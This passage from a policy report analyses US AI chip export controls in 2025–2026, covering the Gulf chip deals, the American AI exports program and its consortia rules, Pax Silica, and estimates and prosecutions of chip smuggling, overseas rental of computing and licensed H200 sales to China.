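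Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a data center's defenses would help an attacker. But the government could publish the general standard and the penalties without revealing those details, as BIS did for validated end users in January 2025.

### Is bargaining better than a published rule?

Bargaining, unlike the uniform Tier 2 quota, lets the government fit the terms to each buyer. Washington could offer Qatar 300,000 chips and reserve two thirds of them for American operators. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the November 2025 approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent for future AI agreements. G42's break with Huawei is the best evidence that bargaining can produce real concessions. But BIS could also have obtained such concessions through a general rule, since its guidelines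 for validated end users required companies to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment.

The case that country-by-country deals save time is mixed. Washington could negotiate with the Gulf states before setting terms for the rest of the world, which took until November 2026. But G42 waited six months for its first large authorization, and Qatar waited 18 months for its agreement. Under a published rule, a buyer knows the requirements and can start preparing its application as soon as the rule takes effect.

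Buyers outside the negotiations have the most reason to complain. A country without a large wealth fund or a military role in the Gulf has much less to offer, even if it guards its chips just as well. It also cannot learn from the earlier deals which security measures would earn it better terms. The Diffusion Rule's tiers were unequal too, but any company in Tier 2 could read the requirements for becoming a validated end user.

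Each concession also affects the next negotiation. Leber and colleagues expect Israel and other Gulf states besides Saudi Arabia to ask for what the Emirates received in July 2026. Qatar received stricter terms only four months later, so it has reason to ask for the same treatment. If Washington agrees each time, the most generous deal will become the standard for every country with enough influence to demand it.

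In August 2025 Trump loosened restrictions on sales of less advanced chips to China, on the condition that the chipmakers give the US government a share of the revenue. According to AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf, people there saw this as a sign that chip policy was becoming more transactional. Such payments compensate the government for a risk without reducing it, and they give officials a financial reason to approve sales that security staff would refuse.

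Private money makes the official reasons harder to trust. Four days before Trump's inauguration, investors linked to the Emirates bought almost half of World Liberty Financial, his family's cryptocurrency company, for half a billion dollars, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*. They trace the investment to the Emirates' national security adviser, who is also G42's chairman, and count at least ten later policy actions that benefited the country. The July 2026 rule also favored MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company, with BIS promising to "favorably review" license applications involving it. MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify.

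The report comes from the president's political opponents, and the timing of the investments does not prove that they influenced chip policy. The Emirates' military cooperation and break with Huawei could also explain the policy. But when the government keeps the security terms secret, it cannot easily show that those terms, rather than the investments, decided who got the chips.

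## The full-stack AI export packages, July 2025 to late 2026

While the Trump administration negotiated with the Gulf states, it was setting up a program to sell American AI to the rest of the world. Groups of companies put together full-stack packages, each combining hardware, data services, models, security and applications. US officials then help them find foreign buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf deals set terms for buyers who already wanted American chips, whereas the export program is meant to attract more buyers and places most of its requirements on the sellers.

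### Executive Order 14320

President Trump ordered the program on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The order's stated policy is to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Trump also wanted the world to adopt American standards and ways of governing AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, released the same day, proposed exporting the full stack to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The order sets no test that a country must pass before it can buy.

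The order required the Commerce Secretary to ask industry for proposals. Each proposal had to cover all five layers of the stack, name its target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help the companies wanted. The Commerce Secretary chooses the packages after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office.

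A group of agencies under the Secretary of State coordinates the financing. The order relies on existing laws that let three agencies support exports:

- The Export-Import Bank can make direct loans and guarantee loans from others.
- The International Development Finance Corporation can invest in projects, guarantee credit and insure against political risks, such as a foreign government seizing a data center.
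- The Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies and technical assistance.

The order provided no new money for the program. The Institute for Progress says the program's funds are modest and far from enough to support American companies everywhere. It also thinks the government lacks the diplomatic and technical capacity to make deals in every market.

Every proposal had to comply with existing export controls, the limits on American investment in certain foreign technology companies, and guidance from BIS, so the order removed no license requirements. In July 2025, a package with H100s still needed a license to go to the Emirates but not to Malaysia.

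The State Department also had to look for foreign regulations that hold back American sales and help partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules. The order does not make favorable regulation a condition of buying, but American officials will probably raise the issue with governments that tax or regulate American technology companies.

### The call for proposals

The Commerce Department asked for comments on the program on October 28, 2025, and later extended the deadline from November 28 to December 13 (Federal Register, 2025). CNAS (2025) advised the department to be flexible about which companies could take part and to concentrate its limited resources on "swing markets", where private companies might invest less than would serve American interests.

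In March 2026 the department announced a call for proposals, and it accepted applications from April 1 to June 30. Under Secretary William Kimmitt argued that continued American leadership in AI depends on exporting the technology to allies (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026).

This first call was for pre-set consortia, which are standing teams that offer a complete package before they have a particular customer. The detailed terms are in a Federal Register notice (2026). Each consortium needs an "anchor member" to lead the team and submit the proposal. The anchor must be an American company with experience selling abroad, and American subsidiaries of foreign companies do not qualify. For each layer, the company supplying the largest share by value must also join the consortium.

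The notice bars a consortium from having a member, subcontractor or local partner that is based in a "country of concern" or majority-owned from one. The 2026 defense authorization act lists these countries, which include China. The other limits vary by layer.

| Layer | What it includes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | US content should make up at least 51% of the value |
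| 2. Data | Systems for collecting, preparing and labeling data | No provider from a country of concern |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | The model's owner must be at least 51% American, with an exception for open models |
| 4. Security | Protection for the models and systems | No provider from a country of concern |
| 5. Applications | Software for uses such as health care, farming or defense | No provider from a country of concern |

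The hardware limit could be hard to meet because US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, and TSMC makes many of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Suppose a package has $60 million of Taiwanese-made chips and $40 million of other hardware. If 90% of the other hardware's value counted as American, it would contribute $36 million, and the chips would have to contribute the remaining $15 million, a quarter of their value. Much of what a buyer pays for an Nvidia chip goes to American designers, but it is unclear how much of that the definition covers.

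A package that misses the 51% target can still qualify, and the department may simply ask the consortium to adjust it.

A consortium must disclose any hardware-layer products from companies in countries of concern, including China, but the notice does not ban these products outright if the supplier is not a member, subcontractor or local partner. The guidelines for validated end users were stricter on this point.

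The department was stricter about models. It refused to designate any package with an open-weight model from a country of concern, which rules out DeepSeek's models. The notice does not address American models built by further training a Chinese model.

Foreign companies can join a consortium but normally cannot supply closed models. In exceptional cases, the department can approve a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" as the main hardware supplier or the model provider in a package for its home country. A French developer's closed model could thus be part of a package for France but not for Germany. If the developer published the weights, an American company that handled deployment, security and support could include the model in packages for both countries.

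### Security and selection

An applicant had to describe how it would protect the software and AI systems in its package and name the American cybersecurity standards or comparable frameworks it would follow. The notice suggests two publications by NIST, the US standards agency, but sets no minimum level. Its requirements are far less demanding than the guidelines for validated end users.

Applicants also had to describe their export compliance programs and identify products, destinations or uses that might raise export-control problems. They did not have to name the end users, because they might not know them yet. The department could therefore examine the seller before designating a package, but often could check the buyer only afterward.

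The department promised to designate every package it found to be in the national interest. It did not score proposals or limit how many it would designate. It would consider each package's compliance with the program's rules, contribution to the executive order's goals, national security risks and cybersecurity. Proposals would generally be stronger if they targeted a country with real demand where a buyer was choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern.

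This preference resembles the CNAS recommendation to focus on swing markets, but the department could still designate a package for any country, and applicants chose their own targets.

### The 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The notice allowed 14 business days to check that an application was complete and another 60 calendar days to decide. A complete application filed on the last day would therefore have received an answer by about September 19. The department announced the first designations about eight weeks later, on November 16. By then it had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program.

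It chose 33 packages, or 42% of the applications. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted 19 anchor companies, several of which lead more than one consortium. They include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Armada (2026) also announced that it had become a team leader.

Salesforce, a business software company, is one of the 33 groups the US picked to export AI packages. Its package runs on its own cloud system, according to *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026). Informatica manages the data, and the AI agents use models from Salesforce and other companies. Salesforce already supplies governments in more than 30 countries.

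A full-stack package need not involve shipping any chips to the buyer, because cloud services count as part of the hardware layer. A foreign ministry could buy the software and pay for computing that stays under an American company's control. Conditions on that computing are easier to enforce than conditions on chips the buyer owns, because the seller can cut off the service. But the notice only requests information on who will operate the package after the sale, and does not require the operator to be an American company.

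Designated packages join a "menu" that American diplomats and trade officials show to foreign buyers. The department promised each package at least one of the following benefits, when officials consider it in the American interest:

- introductions to foreign officials and support in particular negotiations;
- a place at the program's events;
- priority in the review of export licenses;
- priority referral to the agencies that provide financing.

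None of these guarantees a sale. The department does not promise to approve a license, and each financing agency applies its own lending standards and can also support a rival consortium or an American company outside the program. IANS points out that selection gives companies access to government support and is not an export contract.

Priority in licensing helps only if the buyer needs a license, so it would not help a company selling to Germany or Poland. It became more useful in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the license requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. However, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) exempts American companies in those countries if they meet certain reporting requirements. The benefit will therefore mostly go to packages in which a local company owns the chips. It also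 shrinks as more packages receive priority, because BIS cannot process every application first.

On November 30 the department was due to open a separate route for on-demand consortia, which form around a single export deal. These need to supply only the layers the customer wants, so a company could apply to sell chips and security, for example, without finding a partner for farming software. Because the customer is known from the start, officials could examine the buyer before supporting the deal. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office that is to become the main gateway for American AI exports.

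*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) mentions a data center in South Korea as the first project marketed under the program. South Korea could already buy American chips without a license.

### What sellers and buyers have to do

The program asks much more of the American seller than of the foreign buyer.

| | American seller | Foreign buyer |
|---|---|---|
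| Ownership | The anchor must be American, and no participant may come from a country of concern | No test in the program, though export rules still depend on the buyer's headquarters |
| Chinese equipment | Disclose any in the hardware layer | No duty to remove any |
| Security | Describe the protective measures and the standards they follow | Whatever the contract or an export license requires |
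| Use of the technology | Have an export compliance program and flag known risks | Obey the export rules and any license conditions |
| Checks | The Commerce Department reviews the proposal | Inspections or reports only if a license calls for them |

The buyer's obligations thus come almost entirely from the older export controls. A German company could buy a package and face only the general bans on certain users and uses. A Saudi company buying the same package would need a license, and BIS could require inspections or customer screening as a condition of that license.

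Some limits on the seller affect the buyer indirectly. A Thai bank that usually hires a Chinese-owned company to install its computers would have to choose another installer for the American package. It could still keep Huawei equipment in the rest of its network, because the notice covers only what the consortium supplies.

*AI Consortia*, the U.S. Department of Commerce's website for the program, promises help with deals between designated consortia and "trusted foreign buyers". The call for proposals does not define a trusted buyer, so there are no published requirements for companies to meet, as there are for validated end users.

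Even supporters of the program want firmer rules. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that exports create jobs and spread American standards. It also calls for "rigorous and consistent security rules" to stop the diversion of chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing.

### Pax Silica

The America First Policy Institute presents the export program as one of two landmark efforts begun in 2025. The other is Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centers. Its first signatories, in December 2025, included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

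Countries join by signing a declaration of shared aims, not a treaty. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department added a program in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies.

Membership in Pax Silica does not give a country unrestricted access to American chips. Singapore was one of the first to sign, but it began to need licenses in November 2026. Qatar reached its chip deal with the U.S. Department of Commerce ten months after joining, and it still had to accept security requirements specific to that deal. Membership may help a country negotiate with Washington, but Washington has published no promise of better chip terms for countries that secure their mineral supplies or exclude Chinese vendors.

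### Would the sales happen anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil think the program leaves the main strategic decisions to industry. Consortia choose the countries and products, and the government supports whichever consortia apply. The government may be talking to foreign partners in private, but it has not publicly told companies what those partners need, so companies are likely to propose deals they would have pursued without help.

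Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* similarly predicts that "commercial gravity" will pull consortia toward easy markets. It traces the program's premise to the first Trump administration's Clean Network, which promoted trusted suppliers of telecommunications equipment and proposed to help pay for them. The Biden administration also drew on the competition with China over 5G when it offered to be the preferred partner of developing countries.

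The data-center company in the first section's example would buy American chips without government support, because they leave it with $85 million a year after it meets the conditions, compared with $70 million from its best alternative. If Washington added a loan guarantee worth $5 million a year, the only effect would be extra money for the company and its suppliers to share.

Now suppose a Chinese supplier improves its offer until the alternative is worth $88 million. The company would turn down the American chips without the guarantee, because they would leave it with $85 million, but would accept them with the guarantee, which raises that to $90 million. The guarantee changes the decision only if the alternative is worth between $85 million and $90 million. Officials cannot observe these values directly, and every applicant has a reason to say its deal depends on federal help.

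CNAS wanted the government to spend public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver. Winter-Levy and Tawil agree with the aim but admit that it is hard to achieve, because a deal that needs government support is also more likely to be a "white elephant" with no sustainable business behind it. The countries where China is a serious competitor are also the most likely to want to deal with both the United States and China.

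Winter-Levy and Tawil would have officials ask whether a deal has a serious customer in a contested country, and whether the technology would be hard to replace once in use. To judge whether the deal can succeed, officials would look for evidence that the customer intends to buy, a business plan, and a seller with a good record. Winter-Levy and Tawil credit the government with already asking on-demand consortia for the first two. Letters from interested buyers were optional for pre-set consortia.

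Winter-Levy and Tawil want the government to start the deal itself in a few important cases. The Commerce Department and the Trade and Development Agency would turn a foreign partner's needs into a detailed request, collect offers from American companies and let the partner choose. Federal lenders would then support the winning offer. They recommend doing this sparingly because officials can misjudge demand and visible American involvement may put buyers off in many countries.

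They also want companies to verify their customers, protect their systems and guard against smuggling before they get support. The program could require this. With a guarantee worth $5 million, the company in the first version of the example would accept conditions costing up to $35 million a year, up from $30 million. Washington could offer the guarantee in exchange for better security, but the call for proposals requires nothing of the buyer.

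### Buyers' fear of dependence

A full-stack package is harder to give up than a shipment of chips. A hospital system that relies on one consortium for its records, models and applications would have to replace all of them to change supplier. Winter-Levy and Tawil want the government to look for such "sticky" uses because they give American companies a base for later sales, but buyers worry about how hard it would be to switch.

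Suppose that after a few years, leaving the American package would cost the data-center company $20 million a year in rewritten software and retrained staff. The value of its alternative would then fall from $70 million to $50 million, and Washington could raise the cost of its conditions from $15 million to as much as $50 million before the company would leave. If the conditions still cost $15 million, losing access for a year would cost the company $35 million, compared with $15 million before. If it could earn $5 million by secretly serving forbidden customers, a one in seven chance of getting caught would now be enough to deter it, down from one in three.

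A buyer's dependence on American suppliers makes conditions much easier to enforce, which helps prevent misuse. But the buyer has no assurance that Washington will use this power only for security. A government that foresees this problem may reject a package that would benefit it at first, or pay extra to keep a Chinese supplier for some of its systems.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the Diffusion Rule as largely defensive and Trump's policies as more aggressive and transactional. According to the analysis, the United States seems to be moving toward a worldwide licensing system in which a country might need White House approval to build digital infrastructure or train its own frontier models. Chinese academics have an interest in presenting American technology as risky, and the worldwide licensing rule that the administration considered in early 2026 never took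 effect. But the Emirates' change of status in July 2026 and the five countries added in November show that Washington can quickly loosen or tighten a country's terms.

*America's AI Export Strategy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, welcomes the export program but warns that the United States will lose deals if it dismisses its partners' concerns about sovereignty. It recommends that Washington respect other countries' right to regulate and tax technology companies, as long as they do not discriminate. By contrast, the executive order tells the State Department to look for foreign regulations that make American products less competitive.

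The provision for national champions is a partial answer, since it lets a country keep its own hardware supplier or model developer in an American package. But each case requires approval, and few countries have a company that could fill either role. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest that competition between American companies would reassure buyers that they will not be tied to one supplier. That would protect a buyer from high prices or poor service, but not from a change in US policy, because the same export rules apply to all the American suppliers.

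## How excluded users obtained American chips: smuggling, rented computing and approved sales

Every version of the US rules has aimed to keep the most powerful American chips away from Chinese companies, but in 2025 and 2026 those companies still gained access to large numbers of them. Smugglers took chips into China, data centers in nearby countries rented them out, and the US government began licensing sales of the H200. This affects the terms Washington can set for other buyers, who have little reason to accept conditions if they can get chips without them.

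### How many chips smugglers moved

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power and 13 times the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a Tier 2 country.

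To reach this figure, Epoch first added up the publicly known cases in which chips had left legitimate supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, involving Supermicro servers and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of that. Epoch then lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

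The last adjustment matters most. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged chips really arrived. If journalists and investigators discover a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch's middle assumption, the true total is

130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000.

The total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.3 million at 10%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch drew partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

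The second method starts from the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal and reporters can talk to dealers. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. This gave a middle estimate of 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100 equivalents, using Epoch's conversions.

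| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took much of its dealer model from CNAS. A mistake about the dealers would therefore affect all three.

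Customs data are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers who lied to Malaysian customs but not to Chinese customs would create such a gap. But countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons too, and the data do not identify the chips inside the servers.

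C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defense industry. The quantities are far smaller than Epoch's estimate, but the purchases are documented, and they show that restricted chips reached the kind of user that worried BIS most.

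### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

The largest criminal case concerns servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan general manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and an alleged "fixer", Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China inside servers, according to Fortune (2026). They did not accuse Supermicro itself.

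eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the alleged route. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. A logistics firm there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. About $510 million worth allegedly made this journey in three weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch notes that this is the only amount the indictment explicitly places in China, although prosecutors also say that most of Company-1's orders ended up there.

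Police arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Hart (2026), in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*, mentions the conviction of a Supermicro contractor, probably Sun.

A second case became public in October 2026, when agents arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). Greg Lui allegedly used his company, Earthmade Computer, to send the servers to China without licenses in 2023 and 2024 (CNA, *US arrests man over alleged smuggling*, 2026). Prosecutors say the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, and Lui could face 20 years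 in prison (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

The Hao Global case is much smaller but has already led to a plea deal, from which Epoch takes its figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. That is about 1% of the chips on Epoch's list. The evidence for most of the chips on the list still comes from indictments and press reports.

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. The number of charges is a poor measure of how much smuggling occurs, since it also rises when investigators try harder. But the cases show how smugglers work and why they liked Southeast Asia. A sale to a Malaysian company needed no license, so BIS did not review the buyer before the chips left.

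### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in 2023, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. When Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's data centers, it found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but Megaspeed could also have stored or sold them to someone else, so Epoch's calculation allows for none having reached China.

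Senator Tom Cotton complained about the company in an October 2025 letter, calling it a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). C4ADS says only that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

BIS had been investigating since 2024, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether Megaspeed's local unit re-exported chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). Malaysian police have been investigating since April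 2025, but the home minister would not say whether they had found evidence (Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026)).

In November 2026 the case drew in Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, after reports that he had had an affair with Alice Huang. Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reported his resignation on November 12. By November 25 he was president and chief executive again, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026). The public claims about him should be considered separately.

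On December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)). He noted that Nvidia sells chips to other companies, which build the computers. His statement is still a large change for Nvidia, which claimed in 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion.

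*Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies determined that Alice Huang was working for China and had given its government information. Jensen Huang says he does not believe this and never gave her confidential information. The investigation is also in dispute. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly contacted BIS investigators in August 2025 and said that Under Secretary Kessler had given permission. The Commerce Department denies that Kessler authorized this, and Democrats in Congress are asking whether Nvidia got special treatment.

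Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by December 1, and most of the story comes from unnamed officials (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). No public evidence establishes that Huang or Nvidia knowingly helped anyone smuggle chips.

The government's reliance on Nvidia matters more for export policy than the personal allegations do. Nvidia knows who bought its chips and counted the ones in Megaspeed's data centers, but it also earned billions of dollars from the sales it was checking.

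### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad for ordinary commercial training usually breaks no American rule. The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology. When a company in Shanghai rents servers in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and the customer receives only the results of the computation, so no chip is exported to China. BIS could still restrict the customer if it were on a sanctions list, or if the provider knew the work was for weapons or military intelligence.

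The best-known example involves a Chinese company that the Wall Street Journal did not name. In March 2025 its engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in data centers there, and planned to take the finished models home (Fortune, 2025). The company had earlier rented computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore began scrutinizing AI exports, the Malaysian data center asked the Chinese company to register a company in Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

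Later press reports described INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent using thousands in Japan through a local cloud company. A CBS investigation found that American firms with Chinese owners had obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold some of them to companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)). Selling a chip to a company inside the United States is not an export, so these firms' purchases would not have needed a license.

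Epoch's estimate of 660,000 excludes rented computing, for which there is no comparable estimate. Journalists learn about a rental contract when someone tells them, so it is unclear what share of all contracts the known cases represent.

Renting leaves the United States with more control than smuggling does. A provider can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut the customer off, and China would not have the chips during a war. But a company that only wants to train a model gets equally useful weights whether it rents the chips or owns them.

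### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. In mid-2026, officials in Washington argued about whether that requirement had lapsed by accident.

The Diffusion Rule had moved and restructured older license requirements as part of its worldwide system. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, some companies' compliance staff asked whether those requirements were suspended too. If they were, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy Blackwell chips as freely as a Malaysian company could.

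On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On Sunday, May 31, BIS published guidance saying that the license requirement had never lapsed. Bloomberg then reported that some officials privately disagreed and thought the policy had left a gap.

BIS has the better legal argument if the non-enforcement announcement restored the pre-2025 rules, as Baker McKenzie read it at the time. But a company that bought chips between the May 2025 announcement and the later guidance may reasonably have misread a situation that BIS had created. That gap lasted a little over a year, not the nearly 18 months Tech Times describes. Nobody has published a count of chips sold to Chinese subsidiaries in that period. The guidance leaves sellers open to prosecution for those sales,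 but it did not stop the subsidiaries from renting chips.

### Licensed sales to China

The US government also changed which chips Chinese companies could buy openly. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20. In July it agreed to allow sales, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% share. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on chips of this kind, which lets the government collect its share when the chips pass through the United States.

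BIS also changed its review policy in January. It had normally refused licenses for chips such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X, and now it would consider each application if certain conditions were met:

- The sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer had procedures for compliance and for screening its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

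The approved sales give China, the country that the controls were originally meant to exclude, conditional access to American chips. The first condition is hard to reconcile with the chip shortage. The Institute for Progress argues that the 250,000 H200s Nvidia had made for China used scarce manufacturing capacity that would almost certainly have gone to American customers. The second condition relies on Chinese companies to police themselves, and American inspectors have little access in China.

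On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records on chip export approvals that the government normally keeps confidential. From December 2025 through May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the buyers.

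| Chinese group | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |

The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests a limit on how many each buyer can get from each supplier, so ByteDance and Tencent could get twice as many by buying from both. Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

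An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The approved chips would therefore have added at least 879,000 H100 equivalents, more than Epoch's middle estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

The chips may never have arrived, however. The records are dated May 11, 2026 and mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia had said in March that it was starting up H200 production for China (Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*), but it later said it had stopped shipping the chips. The records are strong evidence of what Washington was willing to allow. They do not establish what China received, and they cannot rule out deliveries after May 11.

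The approvals make strict terms harder to justify to other countries. A Malaysian company might reasonably ask why it should accept audits to buy chips that BIS was prepared to let a Chinese company on the Pentagon's list buy.

### Finding chips after a sale

People who disagree about export controls tend to agree that BIS has too few staff to carry them out. SIA doubted that BIS could run the Diffusion Rule, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that wants tighter controls, says the agency lacks the resources to stop smuggling. Investigations can be slow. BIS opened its Megaspeed case in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025, but no charges had followed by December 2026. Cooperation between governments can also be slow. Singapore asked for American help in September 2025 and says it received little, according to Public Trust Tracker.

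Inspections can also fail. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro case filled warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas meant to convince the manufacturer's compliance staff that the real ones were still in Southeast Asia. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that the indictment mentions a Commerce Department check in December 2025, about seven months after the $510 million in servers had allegedly gone to China.

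An inspector who tests machines does not need to test many. One prosecution involved an inspection of 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Suppose a tenth of a stock that size is missing or fake. If the inspector picks 30 servers at random, switches them on and compares their serial numbers with the sales records, the chance of finding at least one bad server is

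1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

Inspectors who only counted boxes would not detect any of the replicas. The harder problem is getting inspectors to enough sites before the chips are moved.

Washington has also asked other governments to watch for smuggling. In March 2025 it wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not, in the Malaysian trade minister's words, "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune (2025)). CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes giving private companies more of the work. The government would certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping firms, which would report to BIS through digital waybills. An approved firm would have been less likely to repack the servers in unmarked boxes. Certification would do less to stop a scheme run from inside the manufacturer, as prosecutors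 allege happened at Supermicro.

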